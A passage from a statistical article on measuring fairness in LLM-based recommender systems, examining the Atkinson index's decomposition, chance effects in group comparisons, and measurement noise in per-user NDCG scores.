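| Atkinson index | 0.015 | 0.636 |

Of the eight runs on ML-1M, this one had the highest mean NDCG and was the fairest between groups by all three measures. It was also the fairest between individuals by the Gini and Atkinson indices, but the least fair by standard deviation.

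Mentioning personal attributes usually made little difference. The exception was Ministral on the music data, where the mean NDCG fell from 0.310 to 0.208. The SD between individuals also fell, from 0.377 to 0.334, but the Gini index, whose denominator shrinks with the mean, rose from 0.638 to 0.750.

### The Atkinson index and its exact split

The economist Anthony Atkinson devised this index to measure how much welfare a society loses through inequality. It relies on an equivalent score, the score that would be just as good overall if everyone had it:

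equivalent score = (mean of S(u)^(1 − ε))^(1 ÷ (1 − ε))

Atkinson index = 1 − equivalent score ÷ μ

Here ε is the degree of aversion to inequality and is unrelated to the tolerance for envy. Rampisela and colleagues set it to 0.5, which makes the equivalent score the square of the mean square root. If two users score 0.64 and 0.04, the square roots are 0.8 and 0.2, their mean is 0.5, and the equivalent score is 0.25. The mean score is 0.34, so the index is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.34, or 0.26. By this standard, the system could lose 26% of its total effectiveness and be no worse overall if all users then had the same score.

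Unlike the Gini index, the Atkinson index splits exactly into a part between groups and a part within them:

1 − individual index = (1 − between-group index) × (1 − within-group index)

The split works because the mean of the square roots of all users' scores equals the average of the groups' means, weighted by group size. Replacing every user's score with their group's equivalent score therefore leaves the equivalent score of the whole population unchanged. The between-group index is the Atkinson index after this replacement. The within-group index is the average of the groups' own indices, weighted by each group's share of total effectiveness. For the run in the table, the within-group index is 1 − (1 − 0.636)/(1 − 0.015) = 0.63, almost as high as the index of 0.636 for individuals.

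Neither factor can exceed 1, so the individual index cannot be lower than the between-group index. Rampisela and colleagues report that fairness was worse for individuals than for groups on every dataset and by every measure, but for the Atkinson index the opposite result was impossible.

The between-group index can also be above zero when all groups have the same mean. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, and half of another group of equal size scores 1 and half scores 0, the equivalent scores are 0.5 and 0.25, and the between-group index is 0.03. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) instead uses generalised entropy indices, which split into a sum. The between-group part assumes that everyone receives their group's mean, so it would be zero here.

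Users without a hit affect the Atkinson index in the same way as the Gini index. If a share h of users have non-zero scores, and A₊ is the index among them, then with ε = 0.5

Atkinson index = (1 − h) + h·A₊

In all 24 runs, the index for individuals was within 0.02 of the share of users without a hit, so it added little information beyond the hit rate. A higher ε would have given misses more weight. At ε = 0.75, the minimum is 1 − h³, where h is the hit rate, so the index for GLM on ML-1M, with a hit rate of 0.377, would have been at least 0.946. At ε = 1 or above, a single user with a score of zero raises the index to 1.

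On JobRec, Llama with personal attributes in the prompt had the best SD between individuals of the eight runs, 0.090, but the worst Atkinson index, 0.980, and the worst Gini index, 0.985. It also had the lowest mean NDCG, 0.012, and only about 11 of the 523 users had a hit. Some of the misses may be due to the scoring, because job titles such as "Account Executive - 40k - 70K per year" are so specific that a sensible suggestion can fail to match. Rampisela and colleagues know of no research on how the similarity required for a match affects results of this kind.

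### How much would random groups differ?

Averaging evens out differences between people. If σ is the SD of individual scores, the means of random groups of n users have an SD of about σ/√n. The median group on ML-1M has 31 members, so the individual SD of 0.330 would give a group SD of 0.330 ÷ √31 = 0.059, close to the reported 0.055. Random groups would therefore have looked about as fair as groups based on gender, age or occupation.

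The median is only a rough guide, because small groups vary much more than large ones. With K groups of sizes n₁ to n_K, the expected variance of the group means is about

σ² × (K − 1) ÷ K² × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_K)

Rampisela lists the size of every group, so we can compare what random groups would give with GLM's results, again without personal attributes in the prompt.

| | ML-1M | JobRec | LFM-1B |
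|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 12 | 36 | 29 |
| SD between individuals | 0.330 | 0.183 | 0.380 |
| Reported SD between groups | 0.055 | 0.093 | 0.149 |
| SD expected from random groups | 0.092 | 0.079 | 0.146 |
| F-statistic | 0.468 | 1.035 | 2.188 |

The F-statistic, which Rampisela and colleagues also report, is designed for this comparison. It divides the variance between groups by the variance within them, adjusting for the number of groups and users, and is about 1 for random groups. The value of 0.468 for ML-1M means that group membership accounts for 0.8% of the variance in NDCG, compared with an average of 1.8% for random groups. None of the eight runs on ML-1M had an F-statistic above 1.65, which is below the 1.8 that random groups would exceed about one time in twenty.

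These results do not prove that the film recommendations were equally good for all groups. Only two of the test users were women aged 50 or over who were not working, so even a large disadvantage for such women could have gone unnoticed.

On the music data, the groups seem to differ, but only slightly. All eight runs had an F-statistic of at least 1.8, whereas random groups would exceed 1.5 only about one time in twenty. For GLM, group membership accounts for 0.37% of the variance, compared with 0.17% for random groups. If larger groups get more weight, the excess corresponds to an SD of about 0.017. The reported SD of 0.149 is almost nine times as large because it gives all groups equal weight, and three of the 29 groups consist of one listener each. With random groups, those three listeners would account for two thirds of the expected variance.

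On JobRec, one user may have determined the between-group SD of the Llama run with the lowest NDCG. The groups' mean NDCG in that run ranged from 0 to 0.5. If one group scored 0.5 and the other 35 scored zero, the SD would be 0.082, which is the value Rampisela and colleagues report. The same group had a mean precision of 0.05, so it most likely consisted of two users, one of whom had a single hidden job title that came first in the list. GLM's group means also ranged from 0 to 0.5 without personal attributes in the prompt. With them, the means ranged only from 0 to 0.083, and the between-group SD was 0.023 instead of 0.093.

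Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) describe the general problem in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. The variance between observed group scores is, on average, the real variance plus the average squared standard error of those scores. In their simulations, 5,000 people were split into 5 to 150 equal-sized groups. All six measures they tested overstated the real differences, by more when the groups were smaller and more numerous.

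This explains at least part of the pattern behind the title of *Stairway to Fairness*, in which Rampisela and colleagues found that unfairness between groups rises step by step as they combine more attributes. On ML-1M, the SD would be about 0.015 for random groups the same sizes as the two gender groups, and 0.092 for random groups the same sizes as the twelve combined groups. Measured unfairness would therefore rise as attributes are combined even if personal attributes made no difference.

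Lum and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance and setting negative results to zero. For GLM on ML-1M, the average squared standard error is larger than the observed variance, so the corrected estimate is zero. Their own example is a classifier that used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals suggested that its success at recognising high earners differed by race and by age. After a correction that also accounted for how they calculated the intervals, the results were consistent with no difference.

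Unfairness within groups needs careful calculation too. On JobRec, the within-group SD was higher than the SD between individuals because the study weights each group by its share of total effectiveness. This could not happen if the average gave each user equal weight, since the total variance is the variance between groups plus the average variance within them. Suppose that half of one group scores 1 and half scores 0, and that everyone in a second, equally large group scores 0. The first group gets all the weight, so the within-group SD is 0.5, while the SD between individuals is 0.43.

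### Luck in a single list

The SD of 0.330 between individuals has the same problem in a stronger form, because each individual is in effect a group of one. Each user got one list of ten, scored against a limited number of hidden items. Suppose a system treats all users alike, giving each a 10% chance of a hit every week, and a hit scores 1. After one week, the SD is 0.3 and the Gini index is 0.9. If a researcher averages each user's scores over 100 independent weeks, the SD falls to 0.03 and the Gini index to about 0.17.

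Ekstrand and colleagues describe many ways chance can affect a score. The researcher hides a random selection of each user's items, training can start from different random values, and the same person may want different things on different days. Some of this variation affects the user's experience, since someone who gets a useless list is badly served that day even if the next day's list is better. But if a user loves a recommended film and the dataset does not record this, the low score is purely a measurement error.

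A single score per user cannot separate luck from lasting differences without further assumptions. One possible assumption is that each position in a given user's list has the same chance of holding a relevant item, independently of the other positions. If that chance is also the same for every user, and the mean precision at 10 is μ, then

SD from luck alone = √(μ(1 − μ) ÷ 10)

If users' chances differ, the SD is higher, and the SD of the underlying chances is

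√[(10 × SD² − μ(1 − μ)) ÷ 9]

These formulas give results that vary greatly between datasets when applied to the scores Rampisela reports for NCL, one of the seven recommenders discussed earlier.

| Dataset | Mean precision | Reported SD | SD from luck alone | SD of underlying chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK-video | 0.0140 | 0.0376 | 0.0372 | 0.006 |
| Last.fm | 0.1840 | 0.1552 | 0.1225 | 0.100 |
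| ML-10M | 0.1536 | 0.2195 | 0.1140 | 0.198 |
| ML-20M | 0.1500 | 0.2228 | 0.1129 | 0.202 |

Luck could explain nearly all of the spread on QK-video. It explains only about a quarter of the variance on the film data, where some of the rest comes from differences in users' numbers of hidden films. These estimates are rough because the positions are not independent. For example, a user who likes one film in a series may well like the next, so hits cluster and luck accounts for more of the spread than the formula estimates.

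Repeated measurements would require fewer assumptions. Researchers who evaluate search engines face a similar problem, because they score each query against a limited collection of documents. Robertson argues in *On Document Populations and Measures of IR Effectiveness* that each query's score therefore has its own error, which may depend critically on the number of relevant documents. In *Using Replicates in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Voorhees, Samarov and Soboroff randomly split the documents into several parts, so that each query provides several tests instead of one.

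A similar method could work for recommendation. A researcher could divide each user's hidden items at random into two halves and score the same list against each half. If the errors in the two scores are independent, then across users

covariance of the two scores = variance of users' underlying scores

A user whom the system serves well would tend to score well on both halves, while one who was merely lucky would not. The method needs at least two hidden items per user, preferably many more. It cannot detect luck in the list itself, because that would require several lists per user. In the language-model study, repeating the prompt would not have produced different lists, because Rampisela and colleagues used a setting that makes the models give the same answer every time. They would have had to vary something else, such as which items from the user's history the prompt mentions.

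Another option is simulation, which *Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation* (2023) uses to check how well different evaluation methods estimate a system's effectiveness. The study generates a complete set of user preferences, reveals only some of them to the recommender, and scores the resulting lists against both the hidden items and the full preferences. Comparing the two scores for each user would show the measurement error directly, but only for users who behave like the simulated ones.

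Ekstrand and colleagues ran their film experiment 50 times with different data splits and starting values. The new system's advantage in mean effectiveness was not stable across the runs, but the system consistently reduced the gap between women and men. They report each run's means, overall and by gender, but not how individual users fared, so the results do not show whether the same people repeatedly got poor lists. This matters for fairness because, in their view, low effectiveness has a very different social impact when it falls on users at random than when it mainly affects people whom such systems already serve poorly.
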